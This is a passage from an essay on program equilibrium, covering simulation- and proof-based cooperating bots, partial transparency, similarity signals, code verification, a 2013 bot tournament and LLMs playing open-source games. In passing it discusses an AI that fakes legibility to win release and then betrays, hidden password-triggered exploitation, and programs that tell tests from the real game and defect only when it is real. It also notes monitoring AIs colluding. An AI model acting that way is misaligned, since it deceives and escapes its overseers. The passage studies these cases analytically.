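If ε is below 1/3, Column's payoff rises with q, so he does best by always cooperating, which earns him 3. If ε is exactly 1/3, he gets 3 whatever he does. Two grounded programs therefore form a program equilibrium whenever ε is above zero and no more than 1/3. With a larger ε, Row's program cooperates so often without checking that Column does better by defecting.

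Unlike FairBot, the grounded program is slightly exploitable. If ε is 1%, DefectBot gets 2.03 against it, while the grounded program gets 1.98. Row can cut this loss to a tenth by making ε ten times smaller, but two copies of the program playing each other will then need about ten times as many simulations.

### What to do about CooperateBot

Like FairBot, the grounded program cooperates with CooperateBot instead of exploiting it. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld said it wasn't obvious how bad this was, because a clever player might submit CooperateBot as part of a larger plan. Suppose Column draws his program at random from a long list. The first program is CooperateBot, and each later one cooperates exactly when its opponent would cooperate with the program before it. If Row's program exploits one program on the list, it gains 2 there but loses 3 against the next.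 If each program is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before, exploitation raises Row's expected payoff only when 2 > 3(1 − ε), or ε > 1/3. Below that, Row should cooperate even when she can see she is facing CooperateBot.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, had entered a tournament of such programs and replied that people do submit bad ones. Oesterheld agreed that an entrant should mostly try to exploit them. He guessed that perhaps 30% of the programs in these tournaments do nothing useful.

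It is hard to identify a CooperateBot by simulation. Row's program could run Column's against DefectBot to see whether it still cooperates, but Column's program can read the code it is facing and treat DefectBot as a special case. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a similar way to fool a program that runs its opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent doesn't exploit CooperateBot. A rival that cooperates only with programs that ignore their input will pass this test, because CooperateBot is such a program, and then defect in the real game. The grounded program avoids this problem because it runs the opponent on its own code.

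### Running more than one simulation

A program may need to run more than one simulation, for example to simulate both opponents in a three-player game. In some games it can simulate just one of them, chosen at random, but this can fail if it has to punish whoever defected first. It would also need several simulations to follow a strategy that depends on more than the opponent's last move, such as defecting forever once the opponent has defected.

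Simply adding another simulation brings back the original problem. Let h be the probability that a program halts if it runs two simulations whenever it doesn't stop at once. It halts if the coin toss stops it or if both simulations halt, so

h = ε + (1 − ε)h²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below 1/2, the probability of halting is at most ε/(1 − ε). If ε is 1%, the program halts only about 1% of the time.

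Their solution is to make all the simulations stop together. Every program receives the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and does the following:

1. It counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. This is the number of earlier rounds in the imaginary repeated game.
2. If there are none, it makes its opening move.
3. Otherwise, it simulates every program, including itself, in each earlier round. It does this by giving them the list with one or more numbers removed from the front.
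4. It then has a record of all the earlier rounds and makes the move its strategy prescribes.

For example, if ε is 0.01 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.004, two rounds come before the 0.004. A program that receives the list starting at 0.35 finds one earlier round, and a program that receives it starting at 0.004 finds none. Every chain of simulations ends at the 0.004.

The number of simulations still grows so fast that, for small ε, the average running time is infinite even though the programs halt with probability 1. But most simulations are duplicates. If the programs store and reuse each result, the average time is finite, and it grows only as a polynomial in 1/ε as long as the strategies are quick to compute.

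### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player more than their threat value. This is almost the full folk theorem for submitted programs, and it doesn't require the players' source code to be identical. The programs can also use the shared numbers as a coin toss, which solves the earlier game where each player either fights or gives way.

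The players still have to agree on a source of random numbers. Their programs also have to punish anyone who uses private random numbers, because these could hide a deviation. Programs with different values of ε still halt together, but they no longer correspond neatly to players in a repeated game.

Under the standard payoffs, Row and Column can do almost as well with private random numbers. Each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on their own action and a part that depends on the other player's. For games of this kind, Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation can sustain every outcome that the players can produce by randomising independently and that gives each of them more than their threat value. This includes the unequal division that Column demanded in the commitment race, so simulation leaves the players with the same problem of choosing between equilibria. Oesterheld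 told Filan that he had mixed feelings about folk theorems because they allow many outcomes that are very bad for someone.

Shared numbers matter more in other games. Suppose an investor has $3 and can keep it or send it to a trustee. If the investor sends it, it doubles to $6, and the trustee can either keep it all or be fair, returning $4 and keeping $2.

With private numbers, the repeated-game programs can't sustain this outcome. Suppose the trustee's program is greedy with a small probability q. The investor's simulations reveal greed with probability at most q, independently of whether the trustee is greedy in the real game. The trustee gains about 4q from being greedy and loses at most about 2q from being caught.

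With shared numbers, both programs simulate the same history. If the trustee's program becomes greedy in the fifth round, the investor's program detects this in every later round and keeps the money. The trustee gains only if the fifth round is the real one, and each round the game reaches has only probability ε of being real.

A simpler pair of programs also works here without shared random numbers. The trustee submits a program that is always fair. The investor's program runs it twice with separate random numbers and sends the money only if it is fair both times. A trustee who was greedy with probability q would expect a payoff of (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than 2. The investor's program can safely run two simulations because the trustee's program doesn't simulate anyone.

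Cooper and colleagues also describe a game that no such arrangement can solve. Three pirates can split 30 gold pieces equally, but any of them could try to run off with 14. To deter that pirate, the other two must both hire a lawyer at the same time, which leaves everyone with 9. Without shared numbers, the two run separate simulations, so one may hire a lawyer while the other notices nothing wrong. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that only simulate one another can't sustain the equal split in this game. Nobody has worked out exactly which outcomes such programs can sustain without shared numbers.

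### Programs built on different principles

Row and Column might write their programs separately, one using proof and the other simulation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the two kinds of program can still cooperate, for example when Row submits FairBot and Column submits the grounded program.

1. If PA proves that the grounded program cooperates, FairBot cooperates.
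2. If FairBot cooperates, the grounded program does too, because it either cooperates at once or copies FairBot.
3. So if PA proves that the grounded program cooperates, it does cooperate. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the grounded program cooperates.

FairBot therefore finds its proof and cooperates, and the grounded program cooperates too. CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", needs only the second step.

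The original PrudentBot defects against the grounded program because the grounded program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's modified PrudentBot can cooperate with an opponent that defects against DefectBot with at least some chosen probability. If that minimum is no higher than 1 − ε, the modified PrudentBot and the grounded program cooperate with each other. CliqueBot still defects against all of these programs.

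The table gives the average payoffs when ε is 1%.

| Opponent | Grounded program's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Its own copy, FairBot or CIMCIC | 3 | 3 |
| Modified PrudentBot | 3 | 3 |
| CooperateBot | 3 | 3 |
| Original PrudentBot | 1.98 | 2.03 |
| CliqueBot | 1.98 | 2.03 |
| DefectBot | 1.98 | 2.03 |

Any two programs in the first two rows are in equilibrium, so players who independently choose different ones have no reason to regret it. In the note's version of the game, ε can be as high as 2/3 because mutual defection yields 1 and exploiting a cooperator yields 4. The note's arguments ignore limits on proof length, which matter most for PrudentBot.

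### Choosing between proof and simulation

If Column's program is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what it will do, but Row's program can still run it. Duclaux and colleagues see simulation and proof as closely related, because a successful run is itself a proof of how the program behaves. But if the program makes random choices, one run shows only what it did with one set of random numbers. If Column's program cooperates 95% of the time, FairBot can't prove that it will cooperate, so FairBot always defects. The grounded program copies the result of a single run, so it cooperates about 95% of the time and responds much more mildly to an occasional defection.

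Filan thought it was wasteful for two grounded programs to keep simulating each other, since the proof that two FairBots cooperate doesn't get longer as the players become more cautious. Oesterheld answered that a program could recognise this pattern, draw the number of rounds at random and skip the simulations. Programs that simulate are also much easier to write, and they avoid the slow search for a proof.

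The two methods also fail differently. When its proof search reaches its limit, FairBot defects and gets at least 2. The grounded program has no such limit, so it usually runs forever if its opponent does. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for at most one second and defects if it gets no answer. BudgetBot can cooperate, but it may defect against a cooperative program that takes too long to run.

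A commenter on the post suggested giving each program a fixed number of computing steps, some of which it could pass on to its simulations. This would guarantee that every run ends. But if Column's program could read how many steps it had left, it might be able to tell the real game from a simulation, and defect only in the real game.

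## Partial, faked and unverified transparency

Programs that cooperate by proof or simulation need the opponent's complete code, and it has to be the code that will run. Players outside a program game rarely have this. Column may know only who wrote Row's program, how it behaved in a few trial games, or what Row chose to show him.

### Beliefs in place of code

Duclaux and colleagues model incomplete knowledge by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. A belief is a list of probabilities, one for each program the opponent might have submitted. A transparency map determines which belief the opponent's program receives when Row submits a given program. Under full transparency, that belief gives Row's program a probability of 1. With no transparency, the belief is the same whatever she submits, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the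 original game.

A program written to read code also needs a rule for acting on a belief about its opponent. In the model, the program works out which programs on the list it would cooperate with and adds up their probabilities. It cooperates if the total reaches a set level between 0 and 1, called its caution. Suppose DupocBot, the proof-searcher with a length limit, receives the belief that its opponent is DupocBot with probability 60%, CooperateBot with 25% and DefectBot with 15%. It would cooperate with the first two, whose probabilities total 85%, so it cooperates at a caution of 0.8 and defects at 0.9. Unlike the original, this DupocBot is exploitable, because the opponent may turn out to be DefectBot.

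### Undetectable deviations

Suppose Column's program sees only the first hundred lines of Row's. Row can write a hundred lines of CliqueBot and then add an instruction to defect regardless. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program and any belief it receives, she can replace the program with one that takes any action she likes and looks exactly the same to the other player.

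If both players have undetectable deviations, the program equilibria in which nobody randomises produce exactly the outcomes of the original game's equilibria without randomising. The proof is short:

1. Take a program equilibrium in which Row's program plays a and Column's plays b.
2. Let x be Row's best reply to b in the original game. She has a program that plays x here and looks the same to Column's program as her current one.
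3. If she submits it, Column's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays b. Row now gets the payoff of x against b.
4. In equilibrium she can't gain by switching, so a must already be a best reply to b.
5. The same argument applies to Column, so a and b are best replies to each other, which makes them a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

Conversely, any such equilibrium of the original game survives, as it does under full transparency.

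In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome left if even one player has undetectable deviations. Suppose Row has them. By steps 1 to 4, her program defects in equilibrium. Column would then get 0 by cooperating and at least 2 by submitting DefectBot, so he defects too.

Economists had found the same problem with contracts. A firm might try to look tough by hiring a manager whose contract rewards aggression, but if rivals can't see the contract, the firm can write a different one. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) showed that under certain standard conditions, unobservable contracts can't serve as commitments.

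Testing a program instead of reading it has a similar weakness. If Column knows only how Row's program behaved on some test inputs, Row can submit a program that passes every test and defects on all other inputs. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters this only if the program can't distinguish the real game from a test.

The condition is hard to meet because Row must be able to disguise every possible change. If a few short programs have no lookalikes, players can still use those to cooperate. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases between complete concealment and complete openness, which Duclaux and colleagues explored by computer.

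### Eight programs and their populations

In their experiments, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, whereas under the standard payoffs the player gives up 2 to raise the other's by the same amount.

The players choose from eight programs. Four are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. The others simulate the opponent against simpler programs:

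| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | Does what the opponent does against CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |

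Under full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups:

- **Full cooperation**, with 2 for each player. Both players use DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9, and may also use CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.
- **Partial cooperation**, with 1.5 for each player. In this single equilibrium, both players choose CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with 1/3 and EBot with 1/6, and they cooperate with each other 11/18 of the time.
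- **Full defection**, with 0 for each player.

DupocBot matters because it lowers the payoff from defecting. If Column uses CooperateBot two thirds of the time and DupocBot otherwise, DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DupocBot. Its average is 2, so Row gains nothing by submitting it. If Column used DupocBot any less often, Row would gain by submitting DefectBot.

Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution, to see which equilibrium a population might reach. Programs meet at random, and a program's share of the population grows when it earns more than average. All 1,000 randomly drawn starting populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot survived together. These three always cooperate with one another, so none has an advantage once the other programs are gone.

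However, every starting population contained some DupocBot, and the result depends somewhat on which other programs are available. Full cooperation also won every time with seven programs (without CupodBot) and with twelve. With ten, it won in 97.5% of runs. The ten included DupocTrollBot, which defects against DupocBot and cooperates with everything else, even DefectBot, so DefectBot earns 3 against it and DupocBot earns 0. Once DupocBot is rare among defectors, it gains only when it meets another DupocBot. When the simulation ended, 23 populations were still defecting.

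For their main results, Duclaux and colleagues also assume that certain proofs don't fit within the search limit. Whether they fit is an open question, and it determines the outcome for two pairs of programs. If they do fit, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation. So the finding holds up fairly well under both changes, but "every population cooperates" is true only of particular sets of programs.

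### How much transparency is enough

For partial transparency, Duclaux and colleagues used two kinds of signal. A behavioural signal gives more probability to programs that act like the submitted one against the eight opponents. A syntactic signal gives more to programs whose code has a similar structure. They measured transparency by the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes:

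t = 1 − H(B | S) / log₂ N

Here N is the number of programs, B is the opponent's program, S is the signal, and H(B | S) is the average uncertainty about B, in bits, after the signal. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, so t = 0.48 means the signal supplies about 1.4 of those bits.

They varied t in steps of 0.01. The table shows the lowest value at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

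| Caution | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a caution of 0.8 with behavioural signals, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection. At t = 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium and every simulated population reaches it. The other thresholds are just as sharp. Below them, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency, where they keep cycling and cooperate about a fifth of the time.

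The sharpness comes partly from the rule the programs follow. As transparency rises, the total probability a program gives to acceptable opponents changes gradually, but its action switches as soon as that probability reaches its caution. A caution of 1 requires full transparency because, with anything less, both kinds of signal leave some probability on every program, including DefectBot.

The content of the signal matters, as well as how much it reveals. At low caution, syntactic signals allow cooperation with less transparency than behavioural ones, but at caution levels of 0.8 and 0.9 they need more. One reason may be that DupocBot and CupodBot have almost the same code with the actions swapped, and DupocBot cooperates with only one of them, so confusing the two matters, whereas confusing DupocBot with TitForTatBot would do no harm.

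The exact thresholds probably don't carry over to other games or programs. If the disputed proofs do fit, there is no single threshold at the higher levels of caution, because cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency. Duclaux and colleagues have not proved that more transparency always helps, since it changes what every program receives and so may change what it does. Their wider interest is AI systems that supervise one another, where this kind of cooperation could be collusion.

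### Seeing only how alike two players are

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each player sees only one number, which measures how different the two players' policies are. Each player submits a threshold and cooperates if the number is at or below it. In the paper's main example, the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

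If both players submit a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. If Row lowers hers to 0.9, the gap between the thresholds is 0.1, so she cooperates only when the noise is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. Column, still at 1, cooperates when the noise is at most 0.9, which happens 90% of the time. In the example, a player who defects keeps 1, and a player who cooperates gives the other 3. Lowering her threshold therefore reduces Row's payoff from 3 to 0.2 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.9.

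This doesn't work under the standard payoffs, where a defector keeps 2. Row then gets 0.2 × 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.1 by lowering her threshold, which is more than the 3 she gets from mutual cooperation. With this kind of noise, what a cooperator gives has to be worth at least twice what a defector keeps, and here it is worth only 1.5 times as much. A more sensitive measure would help. If it doubled every gap, Row would cooperate 70% of the time and Column 80%, so she would get exactly 3 and gain nothing by lowering her threshold.

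More noise isn't necessarily worse, since players can raise their thresholds to match. But if the noise has no upper limit, full cooperation can't be an equilibrium, because players could be sure of cooperating only by ignoring the number, as a CooperateBot does. If the noise is bell-shaped and giving is worth exactly twice what a defector keeps, players in equilibrium cooperate at most half the time.

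Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. Any outcome that gives both players at least their threat values is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. Their proof uses a measure that is 0 when both players submit the intended policies and 1 otherwise. Whoever supplies that number is therefore making the comparison that CliqueBot makes itself.

More natural measures of similarity reduce the problem of too many equilibria. Suppose that copies always look most alike, that the measure treats the players symmetrically, and that a large difference reveals little about a policy. Then, in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff, because a player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy. This would rule out Column's demand for 3.6 against Row's 2.1.

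Players also have to find such an equilibrium. In a more complicated version of the game, Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to respond to each other. Without earlier training, the pairs generally ended in mutual defection. When the networks were first trained against copies of themselves and against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation. The average payoff across all 28 pairs was −2.77, compared with −1 for full cooperation and −5 for mutual defection.

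A player may also give away a change of plan without revealing anything about her policy. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) imagine someone who intends to cooperate but considers defecting. She thinks the other player would notice with probability α and defect in response, and that he otherwise cooperates with probability β. Under the standard payoffs, she should cooperate only if αβ is above two thirds. Even if she is certain that he would otherwise cooperate, she must think the chance of his noticing is above two thirds. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring such beliefs from everyday life into anonymous experiments, where the beliefs lead them to cooperate even though nobody can see them. They cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others detect their lies.

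### Noisy and costly observation

Economists have studied a related problem, in which one player commits to an action and the other sees it imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, discuss an example with two firms, with the leader's payoff listed first:

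| | Follower produces the normal amount | Follower produces less |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces the normal amount** | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| **Leader produces more** | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader produces more and gets 7, while the follower produces less and gets 2. Suppose instead that the follower's information is wrong 1% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader will produce more assumes any report to the contrary is a mistake and still produces less. The leader then does better by producing the normal amount, which gets it 10, so the follower was wrong to be certain.

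The result applies only to equilibria in which nobody randomises. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed that a randomised equilibrium close to the original outcome survives when the noise is small. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer add that real followers are never completely certain what a leader will do, so they have a reason to attend to what they see. A laboratory test, *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

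This difficulty doesn't arise when both players submit CliqueBot, because CliqueBot defects if the texts differ at all, even if the difference could be a misprint. Column also can't gain by submitting a program that skips the check, because Row's CliqueBot would then defect.

When a player has to read the other's program himself, even a small cost can prevent full cooperation. Suppose Row claims to have submitted a program that copies whatever Column does, but she could have submitted DefectBot. Inspecting the program costs Column 0.1. If he is certain that she is honest, he won't inspect, and then she gains by cheating. But suppose she cheats 5% of the time. Inspection then saves him 2 in one game out of twenty, an average of 0.1, which equals its cost. If he inspects two thirds of the time, cheating earns her ⅓ × 5 + ⅔ × 2 = 3, the same as honesty. At these rates neither can gain by changing,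 and they cooperate in 95% of games. So costly reading can support a good deal of cooperation, but only if some cheating remains.

### Looking legible

So far, the signals have been imperfect but honest. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares considers a player who can shape what the other sees. In his example, a person must decide whether to release a powerful AI that would supposedly give her half the universe in return. She doesn't fully understand its code but thinks there is a 50% chance that it will keep the bargain, so she expects a quarter of the universe on average. If she has no better prospect, releasing it may look reasonable.

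Soares objects that she would also release an AI that was going to betray her, because it would look the same to her. Keeping the bargain therefore doesn't affect whether she releases the AI, and breaking it gets the AI twice as much. A bargain works only if her choice depends on what the AI will really do, so a well-founded estimate of the odds isn't enough.

The same distinction applies to Row and Column. Suppose Row's program reads Column correctly and defects whenever he will. Let h be the probability that he cooperates if her program would really cooperate with him, and f the probability that he cooperates if it only looks as if it would. Under the standard payoffs:

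- being honest is worth 3h + 2(1 − h) = 2 + h;
- faking is worth 5f + 2(1 − f) = 2 + 3f.

Honesty is better only if h is more than three times f. If Column accepts 90% of honest programs, for example, he has to accept fewer than 30% of fakes for honesty to be better. If he can't tell them apart, h and f are equal, and faking is better whenever he accepts any programs, even if 99% of the programs he has met were honest.

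A player who would cooperate has a reason to be readable, but Soares points out that she has an even stronger reason to seem readable and then defect. Row could also put the deception in a part of her program that Column doesn't understand. Soares imagines a hidden part that cooperates with readers sophisticated enough to find a password in it and exploits those who can't, including Column. Row then keeps her good reputation among the readers who could have exposed her.

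Column's best protection is to reject anything he can't understand completely, as DupocBot does. If no fake passes, f is 0 and honesty is better no matter how few honest programs he accepts. But he also turns away cooperators whose code is too complicated for him to understand.

Players who see only a similarity score need to know how it was produced. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar they were to the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Six of them always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated once the score reached a threshold somewhere between 60% and 80%. In a further test, the researchers told five models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which have no bearing on how anyone plays. Only two recognised the score as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it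 was 100%. Two others cooperated in response to high scores, so anyone able to invent a score could have exploited them. The fifth defected whatever the score. Kundu and colleagues warn against using signals that nobody can verify.

### Showing that the disclosed code is the code that runs

Even if Column perfectly understands the program Row discloses, this doesn't help him if Row runs a different one. The rules of a program game prevent this, but without a referee Row can disclose CliqueBot and run DefectBot, and Column can't detect the switch.

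A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, can show that Row hasn't altered the text she disclosed, but not what her computer is running. Some processors record the fingerprint of a program as it loads and sign the record with a key built into the chip. Column then has to trust the manufacturer and believe that Row hasn't tampered with the hardware. Cryptographic proofs can also show that a particular output came from a particular program and input, without requiring trust in the machine, but producing one usually takes far more computing than running the program.

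The program's input needs checking too. Row could run CliqueBot but give it DefectBot's code and say that the code is Column's. CliqueBot would correctly find that the texts differ, so it would defect while Column's program cooperated. Even a genuine certificate that Row's program chose to cooperate is useless if she can ignore the program and defect herself, so the certified program must have sole control over her move.

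One way to arrange this is a smart contract, a public program that runs on a network of computers and holds the players' stakes. Neither player can replace the program they submitted, and the contract pays out according to the submitted programs. This works for stakes that the contract can hold, such as digital money. The contract can't make Row help with a harvest, but she could forfeit a deposit for not helping if somebody reliably reported whether she had.

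### The costs of being readable

Opponents can treat a readable player badly for what she is. DupocTrollBot, for example, can read DupocBot's code and single it out. And if a player's code shows the worst division she would accept, Column has a reason to offer her exactly that.

Being able to read can hurt the reader too. In the two-firm example, the follower gets 6 if neither firm sees the other's choice and 2 if the follower sees the leader's. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain that the follower loses because the leader knows the follower will see its choice and takes advantage of that, not because of the extra knowledge itself.

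Code can also contain private information unrelated to whether its owner will cooperate, such as how much money she has or how badly she needs a deal. She might therefore refuse to disclose the code, even if both players would gain from full disclosure. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies programs that reveal private information only on certain conditions, and finds cases where this makes full cooperation possible but unconditional disclosure doesn't. For example, Row's program could keep her finances secret until it had checked that Column's program would reveal his in return and wouldn't use hers to demand a larger share.

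## Whether understanding a theory leads agents to act on it

According to the LessWrong post on the four levels, a player can understand a decision theory deeply and still not act on it, and people in particular struggle to reach level 4. One reader thought people could reach it easily by sending programs to choose for them.

### Sending a program instead

The reader argued that Row and Column can cooperate without reading each other's minds. Each can submit PrudentBot, the program that cooperates with FairBot and exploits CooperateBot, to an arena that exchanges the programs' code and runs them. The players only have to commit to the result, and some arenas could remove even that requirement. If the arena returned mutual defection, the players would do whatever they would have done without it. The reader wanted to correct a popular belief that only AIs can cooperate like this, because only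 AIs can show each other how they think.

The author replied, as described earlier, that modelling, legibility and understanding are all still necessary, but that the programs, the arena and the researchers each supply one of them. Somebody also has to design the system so that these jobs can be separated. The reader answered that the players still don't have to understand anything. If Column knows no decision theory, he may submit a foolish program, and Row will profit.

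The reader is right about the players. PrudentBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so under the standard payoffs, Row gets at least 2 by submitting it, the same as she would get from mutual defection. She gets 5 if Column submits CooperateBot. Row doesn't need to understand the proof to get these payoffs.

But the commitment to accept the result matters more than the reader's wording suggests. If the arena only announced a result and left Row and Column to make the real moves, each would still gain 2 by defecting, so the arena has to control the moves or the payoffs.

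The author also doubted that arenas matter much outside simulated games, because people who could hand a high-stakes dilemma to a pair of programs could probably have coordinated without them. This is partly right, since an authority that can enforce an arena's result could also enforce a simple contract to cooperate. An arena is more useful to players who can't agree on a contract, because each can choose a program alone. The reader answered that programs become part of real life once people give them authority, and that giving them authority is worthwhile wherever negotiation leaves everyone worse off than necessary.

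The post's main claim still holds, because two people in a locked room with no arena have only their understanding to rely on. The objection does show that people can reach level 4 with the right equipment. But that equipment has to exist, and the original PrudentBot can't run on any computer. Ten years before this exchange, some LessWrong users had tried to write programs that could serve as that equipment.

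### A tournament with visible source code

In June 2013, the LessWrong user AlexMennen announced a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for programs that could read each other's code. Each entrant wrote a function in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. The function received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return "C" (cooperate) or "D" (defect). Every program played every other program once. A program that crashed or timed out scored only what it would have by cooperating, and its opponent scored no more than if the program had defected. The winner got half a bitcoin.

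According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three of the twenty-one programs ignored the other programs' code and chose their moves at random, scoring 39, 38 and 36 points. A program whose twenty games all ended in mutual defection, worth 1 point each, would have scored 20.

Luck had a large effect on these scores. Three entrants submitted identical CooperateBots, which scored 24, 26 and 28. A reader therefore ran the tournament another hundred times. The table shows some of the entries, ordered by their average score across those hundred runs.

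| Entrant | What the program did | Official score | Average of 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBots and defected against everyone else | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | Defected in every official game | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| BloodyShrimp | Simulated its opponent and usually copied it | 34 | 34.4 |
| So8res | Simulated its opponent, with many special cases | 33 | 32.9 |
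| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random, half and half | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | Chose at random, half and half | 38 | 32.0 |
| nshepperd | Tested whether its opponent would return cooperation | 25 | 26.6 |
| Three CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 24 to 28 | 26.1 |
| SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | Looked for words such as "quine" and "eval" in its opponent's code | 20 | 24.2 |

With luck averaged out, programs that almost always defected take the top two places from the random programs. One of them, entered by selbram, wasn't meant to defect so often. It was meant to copy any opponent that could correctly reproduce its own code, and selbram had expected many such opponents and a good deal of mutual cooperation.

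Several entrants submitted programs that fell short of what they understood. nshepperd started from PrudentBot's two conditions but dropped the test against DefectBot for fear of provoking other programs, which gave up the chance to exploit the three CooperateBots. The program also crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used Scheme's command for running code. Another entrant wrote a simple program, noticed that it cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, and didn't bother to change it. Someone who submitted a CooperateBot had built more complicated strategies in Python but didn't know enough Scheme to translate them in time.

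Entrants also misjudged one another. Nate Soares, posting as So8res, published a long strategic analysis before the deadline. One reader thought Soares and the other serious entrants had prepared for opponents as elaborate as their own programs, when most of the programs were simple. Many programs didn't test for random opponents, although several people said afterwards that they would have added such a test. This supports the author's view that modelling the other players is separate from understanding the theory.

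The tournament is weaker evidence about the Prisoner's Dilemma itself, because a prize for first place changes the payoffs. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so that any rival that ran it twice would run out of time and score 0 instead of 1. The wait did not raise Quinn's own score, so it made sense only as a way to lower a rival's. Also, nobody measured how well the entrants understood decision theory. The rules forbade copying code, so nobody could submit a ready-made program as the reader had proposed. However, a participant in the discussion of these tournament programs had sketched an algorithm for such a program, MimicBot, which Oesterheld later published as the ε-grounded FairBot.

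One participant also recalled low-stakes Prisoner's Dilemmas at workshops of the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills. Everyone cooperated when people chose openly, but the first time they chose semi-anonymously, somebody defected. The two occasions differed in other ways, so this is only an anecdote, but it fits the author's suspicion that people who credit decision theory for their cooperation often cooperate for other reasons.

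### Language models that write and read programs

Lack of time and unfamiliarity with Scheme held back many of the 2013 entrants, but neither is much of an obstacle for a large language model. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well such models read strategy programs and what programs they write when they play.

In the reading test, twelve models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 88.0% with the comments removed and the strategies' names hidden, and 84.2% with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string, so it was mostly following the logic, not recognising labels. Weaker models improved greatly when they reasoned step by step first.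 Mistral Small, for example, went from 40.2% to 79.7%. Accuracy was lower for programs that make random choices. These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

As calculated earlier, an updateless player does better by cooperating if the other player predicts her correctly more than three quarters of the time. o4-mini's accuracy is above that threshold, but it was predicting how programs treat CooperateBot. Row needs to know how Column's program will treat her program, which may also be reading his.

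In the second experiment, two copies of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, played ten matches against each other. Before each match, each copy saw its opponent's previous program, described a new strategy in words and then turned it into Python. The program could read the opponent's current code while it ran. Each match was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, except that mutual defection gave each player 1. The researchers gave the copies one of three objectives:

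- **Payoff-maximising** players simply had to score as much as possible.
- **Cooperative** players had to score well by cooperating where they could, without deceiving anyone, and could defend themselves.
- **Deceptive** players could mislead their opponents, including through the way they wrote their code.

All three kinds of player generally scored best against cooperative players. Deceptive and payoff-maximising players exploited the cooperative ones, but only moderately. The programs became simpler from match to match, and the players settled on variants of tit for tat.

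The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less after that. The models still responded to each other between matches, when they rewrote their programs. Another model, GPT-4o, judged only 9.9% of the later strategies to have been developed independently of the opponent's previous program. But during a match, the programs mostly went by the history of moves. So this cooperation owes little to program equilibrium, and ordinary reciprocity is enough to sustain it when each match has ten rounds.

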